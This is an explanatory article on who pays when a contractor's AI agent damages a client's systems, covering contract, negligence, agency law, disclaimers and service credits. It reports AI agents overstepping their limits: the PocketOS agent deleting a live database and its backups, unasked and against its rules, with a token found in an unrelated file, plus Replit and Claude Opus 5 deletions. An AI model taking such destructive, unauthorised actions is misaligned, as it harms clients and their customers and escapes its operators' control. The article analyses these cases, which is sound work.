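# Who pays when a contractor's AI agent damages a client's systems

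## The parties, the contract and the damage an agent can do

Businesses often pay outside firms to build and run their computer systems, and those firms now do a good part of the work with AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands or calling other systems. With access to a live system, it can do the same damage as a careless technician, but faster. It can delete a database, overwrite files or take down a shop's ordering service. In the United States, and in England and Wales, who pays for the damage depends mostly on old and general rules: the contract the parties signed, the law of negligence, and whatever insurance each of them holds.

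### The chain and its papers

The client is the business that buys the IT service and whose systems are damaged. The contractor is the firm or freelancer that supplies the service and runs the agent. Contractors seldom build agents from scratch. They usually subscribe to a product, such as a coding assistant, from a tool supplier, and the product runs on a model provider's AI model. One company can be both tool supplier and model provider, as Anthropic is when a contractor uses its coding agent, Claude Code. The cloud host rents out the servers and storage that hold the client's systems and data. Either the client or the contractor may hold the account with the host, which can determine who is able to call the host for help when data disappears.

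Client and contractor usually sign a master agreement, which sets the standing terms of their relationship, including payment, confidentiality, promises about quality and limits on what each side can owe the other. Under it, they sign a statement of work for each job, which lists the tasks, dates and price. Large clients negotiate these documents line by line. A freelancer's whole contract may be a two-page letter or an exchange of emails. The contractor accepts the tool supplier's online terms with a click and can rarely change them. The host has its own online terms. The tool supplier also has an agreement with the model provider, which the client and contractor may never see.

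A contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it. The client can therefore sue the contractor under the master agreement, but it has no contract with the tool supplier or the model provider. If the contractor wants to recover the loss from those suppliers, it must do so under terms they wrote. The client bears the loss until someone makes a successful claim.

To win a claim for breach of contract, the client has to show that the contractor promised something, failed to do it, and by failing caused a loss. A court then awards the money that would put the client in the position it would have been in if the contractor had kept its promise. Parties to IT contracts nearly always agree in advance to narrow this liability.

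A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a promise. The most important tort for damaged systems is negligence, in which one party owed another a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused harm. Tort damages are meant to return the victim to its position before the wrong. Because a tort claim needs no contract, the client may be able to sue companies it never signed anything with, though courts restrict such claims where the harm is purely financial.

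A client may have insurance for its own losses, such as the cost of restoring data, and a contractor may have liability insurance, which pays what the contractor owes to others. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, so the client's insurer may pay the client and then sue the contractor.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened on X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding assistant Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and ran its systems on the cloud host Railway.

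The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found that its login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to clear the error by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway. To do that it used an API token, a string of characters that serves programs as a password, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send a service instructions, and Railway's system carried it out at once without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups attached to the volume disappeared from view with it, all in nine seconds.

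Crane then asked the agent why. It returned a text, which Crane calls a confession, that lists the safety rules it had broken and attributes the deletion to a guess that the command would affect only the staging copy. This text deserves less weight than headlines gave it, because a language model asked such a question writes a new answer and does not look up a record of its reasons. Crane's more useful evidence is that the rules cited in the text match both Cursor's published instructions to the agent and the rules PocketOS had written for the project. The agent therefore ran a destructive command even though both sets of rules banned it.

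The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS loaded a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's recent customers were still in the billing system but no longer in the database. Crane also contacted lawyers.

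Accounts differ on whether the backups were deleted and whether all the data came back. Crane's Saturday post describes the attached backups as gone and quotes Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's version, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the old API command only made the backups look unavailable on screen, that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the customer got everything back. A month later, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the security company Cyera, still reported some recent data as permanently lost. Railway's version of the recovery is better supported, because Crane, who had every reason to complain, confirmed it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete.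 The Cyera version fits the situation that Saturday, when PocketOS was running on the old backup.

In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time that had passed since the deletion without a clear answer from Railway. Reports such as Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* describe a 30-hour outage, but by then the rental firms were working again, with large gaps in their records. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. The rental firms still waited about two days for their data, although Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

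Crane and Railway also disagree about the token, which bears more directly on who should pay. Crane wrote that all of Railway's tokens carried full powers and that nothing on the screen warned of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. A court would find fault with both sides, because a token with full powers was kept in an ordinary file that the agent could read, and Railway's API destroyed a production volume on one request.

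Railway's dashboard already delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours so that a user could undo it, but its API did not. After the incident, Railway extended this delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

PocketOS ran the agent itself, with no outside contractor, on its own account with the host. But it was the rental firms' supplier, so they were in the position of a client. Their working records were in a system that its agent could access, and they had no say in the choice of agent, token or host. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's includes a figure for the rental firms' losses.

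### Other deletions, and how many there are

A Swedish television case involves an ordinary client and contractor, though it is not certain that an AI agent was involved. The production company Mastiff makes the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* for the broadcaster TV4. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of the second season, and that the agent had erased the edit. Örn's (2026) summary of that report, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a technical failure. English-language outlets also covered the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

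According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and blamed human error at the production company, Mastiff, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). If an agent was involved, Mastiff ran it. TV4's version is the stronger of the two because it comes from a named broadcaster and followed an inquiry, though the reports include no server logs or other technical evidence for either. Before anyone can argue about the legal effect of an agent's act, somebody has to establish that an agent acted, and the contractor will often hold the records that would settle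 it.

Most of the public stories involve no contractor. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that sells an AI coding tool, deleted a software company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). A year later Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, on a Russian security news site. The evidence for other cases is weaker. The claim in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* that Claude Code erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists.

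In the Cyera study, Halamish and Tokarev tried to count such events. They gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, security news and online threads in which engineers describe failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out damage by agents and sort it into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of them the agent did harm without any outside attacker. Deletion was the most common kind of damage, with 65 incidents. Another 30 involved a service or machine that stopped working. In one of these, at Amazon's cloud business, an agent deleted and rebuilt part of a live environment and a cost-analysis service went down for about 13 hours, according to the study's summary of a press report.

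These figures support the claim that such damage happens repeatedly, but little more. The study's three main categories add up to 218 incidents rather than 188, and the study does not explain the difference. The PocketOS entry is out of date, as already noted. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) also promotes the company's own product, Agent Guardian, which is meant to prevent this kind of harm. On the other hand, Halamish and Tokarev argue that companies keep many incidents quiet, which seems likely, especially where a contractor and a client can settle privately. They found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, while businesses were adopting coding agents in large numbers. Without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell whether each one became more or less dangerous. The categories also do not separate agents that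 a business ran on its own systems from agents that a contractor ran on a client's, so the number of contractor cases is unknown.

### A loss of four million dollars

Public accounts of real incidents rarely give sums, so the figures here come from an invented case. A client pays a contractor $500,000 a year to run its order system, which is hosted by a cloud company. The contractor uses a tool supplier's agent, which runs on a model provider's model. The agent deletes the client's order database and the backups attached to it. Unlike Railway, the host cannot recover the data. The client has to restore its systems and re-create its records from emails, invoices and payment data, and it loses business in the meantime.

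| Part of the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the systems | $400,000 | 10% |
| Re-creating the data | $350,000 | 8.75% |
| The client's lost profit | $2,250,000 | 56.25% |
| Money the client owes to its own customers | $1,000,000 | 25% |
| Total | $4,000,000 | 100% |

The total is eight times the yearly fee. Even a contractor that kept the whole fee as profit would need eight years to earn it back, and a small firm may not have the money.

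Restoring systems and records costs $750,000, less than a fifth of the total. The rest depends on the client's business. Lost profit grows with every day the client cannot take or fill orders, so a host that restored the data after two days, as Railway did, would reduce that loss and eliminate most of the cost of re-creating records. The $1 million depends on what the client promised its own customers, in contracts the contractor may never have read.

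## Whether the agent's act counts as the contractor's act

In American and English law, the contractor in the invented case cannot defeat the client's $4 million claim just by saying that the AI agent, not anyone at the firm, made the deletions, without an order and perhaps against written rules. Only a person or an organisation can owe the client money, and the agent is neither. The contractor can succeed with a narrower defence, which admits that it ran the agent but says that it chose and supervised the agent carefully and so broke no promise. How much this helps depends on what the contractor promised.

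### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. If a dealer makes the winning bid at an auction for an absent collector, the collector owes the price. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent to agree to do so. Both must be persons, a term that includes companies. A computer program cannot agree to anything, and Powell notes in an article on agency law and AI that the Restatement treats programs as tools of the person using them.

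The computer science and legal ideas of an agent overlap. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* points out that both fields deal with incomplete instructions and with keeping the agent to what the party instructing it wanted. But computer scientists have paid little attention to loyalty and to outsiders who deal with the agent, both of which are central to agency law.

An agent is a tool, so its act is still the contractor's when it breaks its written rules, as the one at PocketOS did. Contractors will be tempted to argue that such an agent had stopped acting for the firm. An employer can often make that argument about an employee, for example when a delivery driver takes the van on a long private trip and hits someone, because the driver was no longer doing the job. The argument fails for a tool, which has no job to depart from. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes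 that the PocketOS agent never exceeded its access, which people had created. The broken rules are evidence that the safeguards were weak.

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants, and is suing Workday as an agent of the employers that used the software. According to Chang (2026), of New York University's law school, the court refused in July 2024 to dismiss the whole case, and in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action covering about 1.1 billion processed applications. The 2024 ruling accepted that a software vendor could be its customers' agent under anti-discrimination statutes. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone, and neither treated the software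 as an agent.

### An actor nobody can sue

People and companies have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in their own name, but AI systems do not. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant has to find a person or company behind it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the same position in the United States, where AI systems count as property and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting them personhood.

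In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family, and the chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

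*Moffatt* concerned a false statement to a consumer, so it does not directly cover an agent that deletes files, and no other court has to follow it. An English court would probably reach the same result on similar facts. The law firm Slaughter and May reports an expert taskforce's view that a court would probably treat a website chatbot's answers as statements by or on behalf of the business whose site it is.

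Some lawyers worry that victims will have nobody to sue because AI agents are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user neither ordered the copying nor knew of it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars doubt whether tort law can hold developers and users liable for such harm, and attributes the doubt to a habit of treating AI as uniquely disruptive. The worry is strongest where a claim depends on what someone knew or intended. A client can show that a contractor broke their contract without proving either.

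One proposed remedy is to give some AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission lists arguments for this, including that it might fill gaps in liability, and arguments against, including that developers could use such systems as "liability shields". It doubts that any present system is advanced enough to justify the change. The change could leave the client in the invented case worse off, because an agent that was liable in its own name but owned nothing would leave the client with the whole $4 million loss, unless the law also required the agent to hold money or insurance. A similar problem arose in Roman law with slaves, who had no legal personality but traded for their masters. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master who had ordered a deal was liable in full, while one who had only given the slave a fund to manage was liable up to the value of the fund.

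### What the English Legal Statement adds

Few claims over harm done by AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers rely heavily on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group with government backing. Barristers drafted the statement with advice from other practitioners and academics. It is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

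The UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms deals with unintentional harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that it leaves out some subjects, including data protection and the making of contracts by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes between businesses in an AI supply chain, with the law of negligence covering cases where no contract applies.

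The drafters' most relevant conclusion for a contractor is that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong. The usual case is an employer, who is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability attaches to a wrong for which someone else is already liable, and a tool is never liable for anything. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the tool.

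Suppose a technician on the contractor's staff carelessly deletes the order database. The contractor is vicariously liable for any tort the technician committed, however well it trained and supervised its staff. If an AI agent deletes the same database in the same way, the client has to identify a person who was careless, such as the engineer who gave the agent an administrator's password it did not need. Usually there will be one. But a contractor that replaces a technician with an agent may have narrowed its liability in tort, although the client's loss is the same. The drafters reduce this gap by concluding that those who develop or deploy an AI system are highly likely to be liable for what it does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

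English law also recognises a few duties that cannot be delegated. Someone who owes such a duty may hire others to do the work but stays liable if they do it badly. The drafters give the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, that uses another company's AI tool to diagnose patients. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

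A client is unlikely to benefit from the rule on non-delegable duties. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes such duties as rare and gives prisons, care homes and schools as examples. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), arose from a pupil's serious injury at a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. A business that negotiated a contract and can dismiss its supplier is in a very different position from a pupil or a patient. Even where the duty exists, it is less clear that the party who owed it would have to pay if the developer of the AI tool was also careful, because the duty in *Woodland* covered the negligence of whoever had taken on the work.

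### A promised result and a promise of care

Whether the agent's act counts as the contractor's act matters less when the contractor has promised a result. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, describes contract liability as strict liability, meaning that a claimant does not have to prove fault. English law generally takes the same approach. If the contractor promised that the client could always restore its database from a backup less than a day old, and no such backup exists, the contractor has broken its promise, whether an employee, a subcontractor, a faulty script or an AI agent destroyed the backup. A force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance, fits poorly when the cause is a tool that the party chose and switched on.

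Many IT contracts require only that the contractor use reasonable skill and care, and under these it matters whose act it was. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses a doctor who reasonably used an AI tool that turned out to be wrong. The doctor will argue that there was no negligence, and if the court agrees, the patient's claim against the doctor fails. A contractor could similarly argue that it picked a reputable agent, limited its access, tested it and monitored it, and that the agent still did something no competent firm would have expected.

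If the contract reads "the services will be performed with reasonable skill and care", the client can answer that the promise is about the service, so the agent's work can be compared directly with a technician's without looking for a careless person. No competent technician would delete a live database and its backups without checking what they were. The contractor will reply that only people can take care, so the court should examine what its staff did. The Legal Statement supports the contractor in its treatment of chatbots, where it looks for carelessness in the decisions about design, testing and deployment and not in the output itself. The client's reading suits contracts better, since a business that pays for skilled work should not receive a lower standard because a machine did it. The courts have yet to settle the point, and a client can avoid the dispute by stating in the contract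 that the contractor is responsible for its agents' actions as if its own employees had taken them.

Contracts often include a clause that treats a subcontractor's acts as the contractor's own. The clause may not cover an AI agent, because the agent is not a subcontractor and the company that sells it may not be one either. Depending on the contract's wording, that company may count only as a supplier of equipment.

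### American rules on autonomous software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. So if the contractor's agent orders extra storage from the cloud host, the contractor will normally have to pay for it. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The comments also cover software that learns and acts autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition. But the Act governs transactions, and deleting a database is not one, so the client could cite it only as an analogy.

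The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban narrow but targeted, reports that the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

A contractor that runs an agent has plainly "used" it. California's ban on the autonomy defence does not create a claim, so the client still has to prove a breach of contract or a tort. The defendant also keeps every other defence, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A contractor could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the cloud host should not have destroyed the backups on a single command. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did is close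 to arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and defendants will probably use the same facts to argue unforeseeability instead. The ban is in the Civil Code beside the general rule on ordinary care, so a court might also have to decide whether it applies to contract claims. That should rarely matter, because autonomy is no excuse for failing to deliver a promised result.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has also rejected the idea of the AI system as culprit. Brinsa quotes him as promising, at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports his argument that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody would say, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said that audit trails, the records of what a system did and on whose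 instructions, "tell the real story".

These remarks have little direct force in a dispute between two businesses. They are not law, as Brinsa notes, and the FTC does not enforce private contracts. Ferguson's example is also easier than the PocketOS case, where nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, requiring companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. A speech is weak support for that prediction, but a contractor that wants to prove it was careful will need those logs anyway.

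### Whose act it was in the four-million-dollar case

In the invented case, the contractor cannot pass any of the $4 million loss to the agent. If the contractor promised that the client could always restore its data from a backup, the missing backup is a breach, and the client can claim the resulting loss, subject to any limits in the contract. If the contractor promised only reasonable skill and care, the client may have to show that somebody at the firm was careless, for instance by letting one set of login details reach both the live database and its backups. If the client has a 60% chance of proving this, its claim is worth $2.4 million on average, before legal costs and any limit on liability. A backup promise that covered the whole loss would make the claim worth $1.6 million more, because the client would not have to prove fault.

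The answer is less clear if the client's staff also give the agent instructions. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who sets the agent's default behaviour, from the deployer, who gives it access, and the user, who makes the request. In the invented case the contractor is the deployer, but the user might be the client's sales manager, who asks the agent to clear out old orders, and the agent deletes every order. The contractor would still have to explain why a sales manager's request could destroy the database. But it could also argue that the client caused part of the loss, and the log of the request would be the contractor's best evidence.

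## What the contractor promised and what it disclaimed

An IT services contract can contain dozens of promises, spread across the master agreement, the statement of work and the technical schedules. If an AI agent deletes a client's data, the client looks for a promise that the contractor plainly broke. A precise description of the task leaves the parties less to argue about.

A large American case illustrates this, though it involved no AI agent. Clorox is suing its IT contractor Cognizant for $380 million over a 2023 cyberattack. It alleges that a hacker phoned the service desk that Cognizant ran, asked for login details and received them without an identity check. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing*, Clorox relies on a 2013 services agreement and on written password-reset procedures that it had given Cognizant. If those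 procedures bound Cognizant, Clorox can compare each call with the written steps and does not have to establish what a competent service desk would have done.

According to Cyber Daily, Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. A contractor whose agent has deleted a database will probably say something similar. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026 a federal court in New Jersey also refused to dismiss a medical practice's contract claim against its IT provider over a data breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northeast Spine Advances Data Breach Suit Against IT Provider* (2026). At this stage, the courts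 have decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach.

### What the client has to prove

If the contractor promised a result, such as a recent backup, the client does not have to prove fault and can show a breach with a monitoring record or a failed attempt to restore the data. The parties can also set an accuracy threshold or name the AI system that the contractor will use, as DAC Beachcroft notes in its commentary on the UK taskforce's Legal Statement. If the contract names a system, the contractor can argue that the client agreed to its use, but it breaks the contract if it switches to another without telling the client.

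A client relying on a promise of reasonable skill and care has to examine how the contractor worked. The contractor's conduct is compared with what a reasonable body of competent people in the same trade would have done, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which summarises the taskforce's draft. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* lists examples of carelessness from the final version, including adopting a tool without proper checks, not explaining to clients how it is being used and not looking for errors in its output. The contractor holds most of the records that would show how it tested, restricted and monitored its agent, and the client will usually need an expert witness to interpret them. Missing records may hurt the contractor, because the draft suggested that a court could treat the claimant's evidence generously where an AI system's workings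 leave a gap in it.

The standard of care also changes with what the trade knows. In early 2025, a contractor might have persuaded a court that few competent engineers expected a coding assistant to wipe a live database. That argument is much weaker now that the Replit and PocketOS incidents have been publicized.

### The terms that the law adds

A freelancer's two-page letter may not mention a standard of work. In England and Wales, section 13 of the *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* then implies a term that a business providing a service "will carry out the service with reasonable care and skill". According to HCR Law's *Spring inspection* (2026), this term applies automatically unless the contract expressly excludes it. A court will enforce an exclusion in a contractor's standard terms only if it is reasonable. The Act does not add a promise that the service will succeed.

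In the United States, the equivalent term for services comes from each state's judges. The Indiana Court of Appeals' *Data Processing Services, Inc. v. L.H. Smith Oil Corp* (1986) concerned a programming firm that had agreed orally to build an accounting system for a petroleum dealer. The system did not work, and the trial judge found that the firm lacked the skill for the job and knew it. On appeal, the court held that anyone who contracts to develop computer programs impliedly promises the skill and diligence that well-informed members of the trade ordinarily have. Lexplug's *Micro-Managers, Inc. v. Gregory* summarises a Wisconsin decision that applied a narrower rule, under which a custom software developer gives no implied warranty unless the client can show negligence. In practice the two rules are close, since both depend on ordinary competence. American contracts often write the standard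 as "good and workmanlike" performance, and Venable's *Contractors’ Construction Warranties* quotes a court that took the phrase to mean what a conscientious worker of average skill would do, with "no requirement of perfection".

Buyers of goods get more protection under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted. It gives them an implied warranty of merchantability, meaning that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer needs the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the Code adds a warranty that they suit that purpose. A seller can breach either warranty without being careless.

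The programming firm's case depended partly on whether software counts as goods. The trial judge thought it did, but the appeal court disagreed. It compared the dealer to a client seeking a lawyer's advice and treated the disks that carried the program as incidental. It distinguished cases about standard packaged software and hardware, which other courts had treated as sales of goods even though the seller also provided training and repairs. A contractor that runs a client's order system for a yearly fee is therefore almost certainly selling a service. AI products can be harder to classify. Fortnow and Kim observe that when the product counts as a service, the provider's own terms are likely to apply instead of the Code.

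### What a disclaimer removes

The Code lets a seller remove both implied warranties under conditions in section 2-316. Vermont's version is the General Assembly's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*. An exclusion of merchantability must use that word and, if written, must be conspicuous, which is why these clauses so often appear in capitals. An exclusion of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous. In the standard text, the words "as is" remove both warranties, though Vermont's version mentions only fitness. The legal outline *Sales and Leases* adds that these words don't remove the warranties if the circumstances indicate otherwise, for example if sellers in that trade customarily repair defects despite such wording.

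Section 2-316 gives far more protection to an express promise. A court has to reconcile the promise and the disclaimer if it reasonably can, and if it can't, the disclaimer is "inoperative". If a contractor undertakes to back up the database every night and another page provides everything "as is", the promise of nightly backups still binds the contractor. New York has enacted the same rule (New York State Senate, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, 2014). This rule is subject to the parol evidence rule, which can stop a party from adding earlier or oral promises to a final written contract. A client whose only assurance about backups came from a salesperson on a call may therefore have no promise to rely on.

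Section 2-316 applies to service contracts at most by analogy. Even so, American and English judges read a contract as a whole and are reluctant to let a general disclaimer override a specific promise. The implied term of care and skill is easier to disclaim because the parties never wrote it into the contract.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers typically sell agent products "as is", and that many terms warn customers not to rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions. A contractor that has accepted such terms from its supplier will be tempted to pass them on to the client, but the client has good reason to refuse. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) argues that such terms come from subscription software, where the customer operates the tool, and fit badly when the provider runs agents to do a job. It proposes borrowing from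 business process outsourcing, in which one company performs another's routine work and answers for its quality. Faegre Drinker (2026) likewise suggests that customers buy a service that uses the agent rather than license the agent itself. A client that already buys a service has this arrangement, and would lose most of its benefit by accepting "as is" terms.

### Why a service credit does not pay for lost data

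Many IT contracts set service levels, which are measurable targets such as the share of each month that a system must be running. If the contractor misses a target, the client receives a service credit, a deduction from its bill at a rate fixed in advance.

AWS's *Amazon RDS Service Level Agreement* (2024), which covers Amazon's hosted databases, uses a typical scale. For a database that runs in more than one data centre zone, the customer receives 10% of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.95%, 25% if below 99%, and 100% if below 95%. Suppose the contractor in the invented case uses the same scale. Its $500,000 annual fee comes to $41,667 a month.

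| Event in a 30-day month | Uptime | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The database is down for ten minutes and comes back empty | 99.98% | $0 |
| The database is down for 30 hours | 95.83% | $10,417 |
| The database is down for five days | 83.33% | $41,667 |

The largest possible credit is about 1% of the $4 million loss. The ten-minute outage shows a more basic problem, which is that uptime does not measure data loss. Amazon counts a minute as unavailable only if every attempt to connect fails, and an empty database still accepts connections.

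Amazon's credits also reduce only future bills, and Amazon gives none for downtime caused by the customer's own voluntary actions. If an agent uses a valid login to delete a database, the host will probably treat the deletion as the customer's voluntary action.

A small credit does little harm if the client can also claim damages. Mallesons, an Australian firm, describes negotiated positions ranging from credits that leave every other remedy open to credits that are the "sole and exclusive remedy", which rules out damages and even termination. Some contracts make credits the only financial remedy until the loss passes an agreed threshold. Software vendors normally try to make credits the sole financial remedy in their standard terms, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2024).

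Mallesons thinks a client keeps its other remedies if the contract does not specify whether service credits replace them. English law may be less generous to the client. SCL's *The Law relating to Service Credits* (2016) explains that if a credit counts as liquidated damages, meaning compensation the parties fixed in advance, courts normally treat it as the whole remedy for that breach. If it counts as a price adjustment, damages probably remain available, judging by the UK Supreme Court's remarks in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). A client can avoid the question by including a sentence in the contract stating that credits do not affect its right to damages.

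Even an exclusive credit limits the client's remedies only for the failure it covers. In the invented case, the contractor would argue that downtime caused the $2.25 million of lost profit and the $1 million owed to customers, so the credit is the only remedy for those losses and the client can claim only the $750,000 for restoring systems and records. The client would answer that the missing data caused all the losses, and that the contract contains a separate promise about backups. The outcome could depend on the wording of the credit clause. Amazon's clause covers "any unavailability or non-performance or other failure" to provide the service, and a contractor could argue that this includes lost data much more easily than it could with a clause about uptime.

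Mayer Brown recommends measuring outcomes as well, such as whether an agent processes 99% of invoices correctly. This suits ordinary quality problems but does little about rare disasters, since an agent that takes 10,000 actions in a month and destroys the database with one of them has been right 99.99% of the time.

### What the client agreed to do

Contracts put duties on the client too. Sprintlaw, which advises small British firms that build AI automations, tells them to list what they need from the client, including login details, timely approvals, licences for outside tools and clean data. Many contractors also require the client to keep its own backups.

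A client that neglects these duties usually keeps its claim but may recover less. In the Indiana case, the programming firm blamed the dealer for constantly changing its requirements and failing to train its staff. The court rejected the argument because one party's conduct excuses the other from performing only if it wrongfully prevents the performance. A client's lack of backups does not prevent the contractor from handling its database properly. The contractor will instead dispute the amount, arguing that its agent caused a short interruption that became a $4 million loss because the client kept no copy. That argument is much stronger if the contract expressly relieves the contractor of liability for losses that the client's backups would have prevented.

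On access rights, the emails often matter more than the contract. If the contractor asked for a restricted login and the client sent an administrator's password to save time, the client has contributed to the loss. If the contractor asked for the administrator's password, the client's agreement to provide it is a poor defence, because the contractor should have known not to ask for it.

Clients usually ask for the right to approve dangerous steps as a protection, but approving a step can leave them responsible for the harm it causes. Mayer Brown suggests that a provider's promise to cover claims by outsiders should not extend to harm from an action that the agent referred to the client and the client's reviewer explicitly approved. Contractors will want the same exception for the client's own losses. An approval should cover only what the reviewer could see. If the request described an unused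 test volume and the agent deleted the live one, the client did not approve that deletion. But the client will probably bear the loss if the request named the live volume, even if a tired manager approved it as the fortieth request of the day. A client that demands approval rights should therefore limit them to a few irreversible actions and assign the reviews to someone who has time to read the requests.

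### Clauses written for agents

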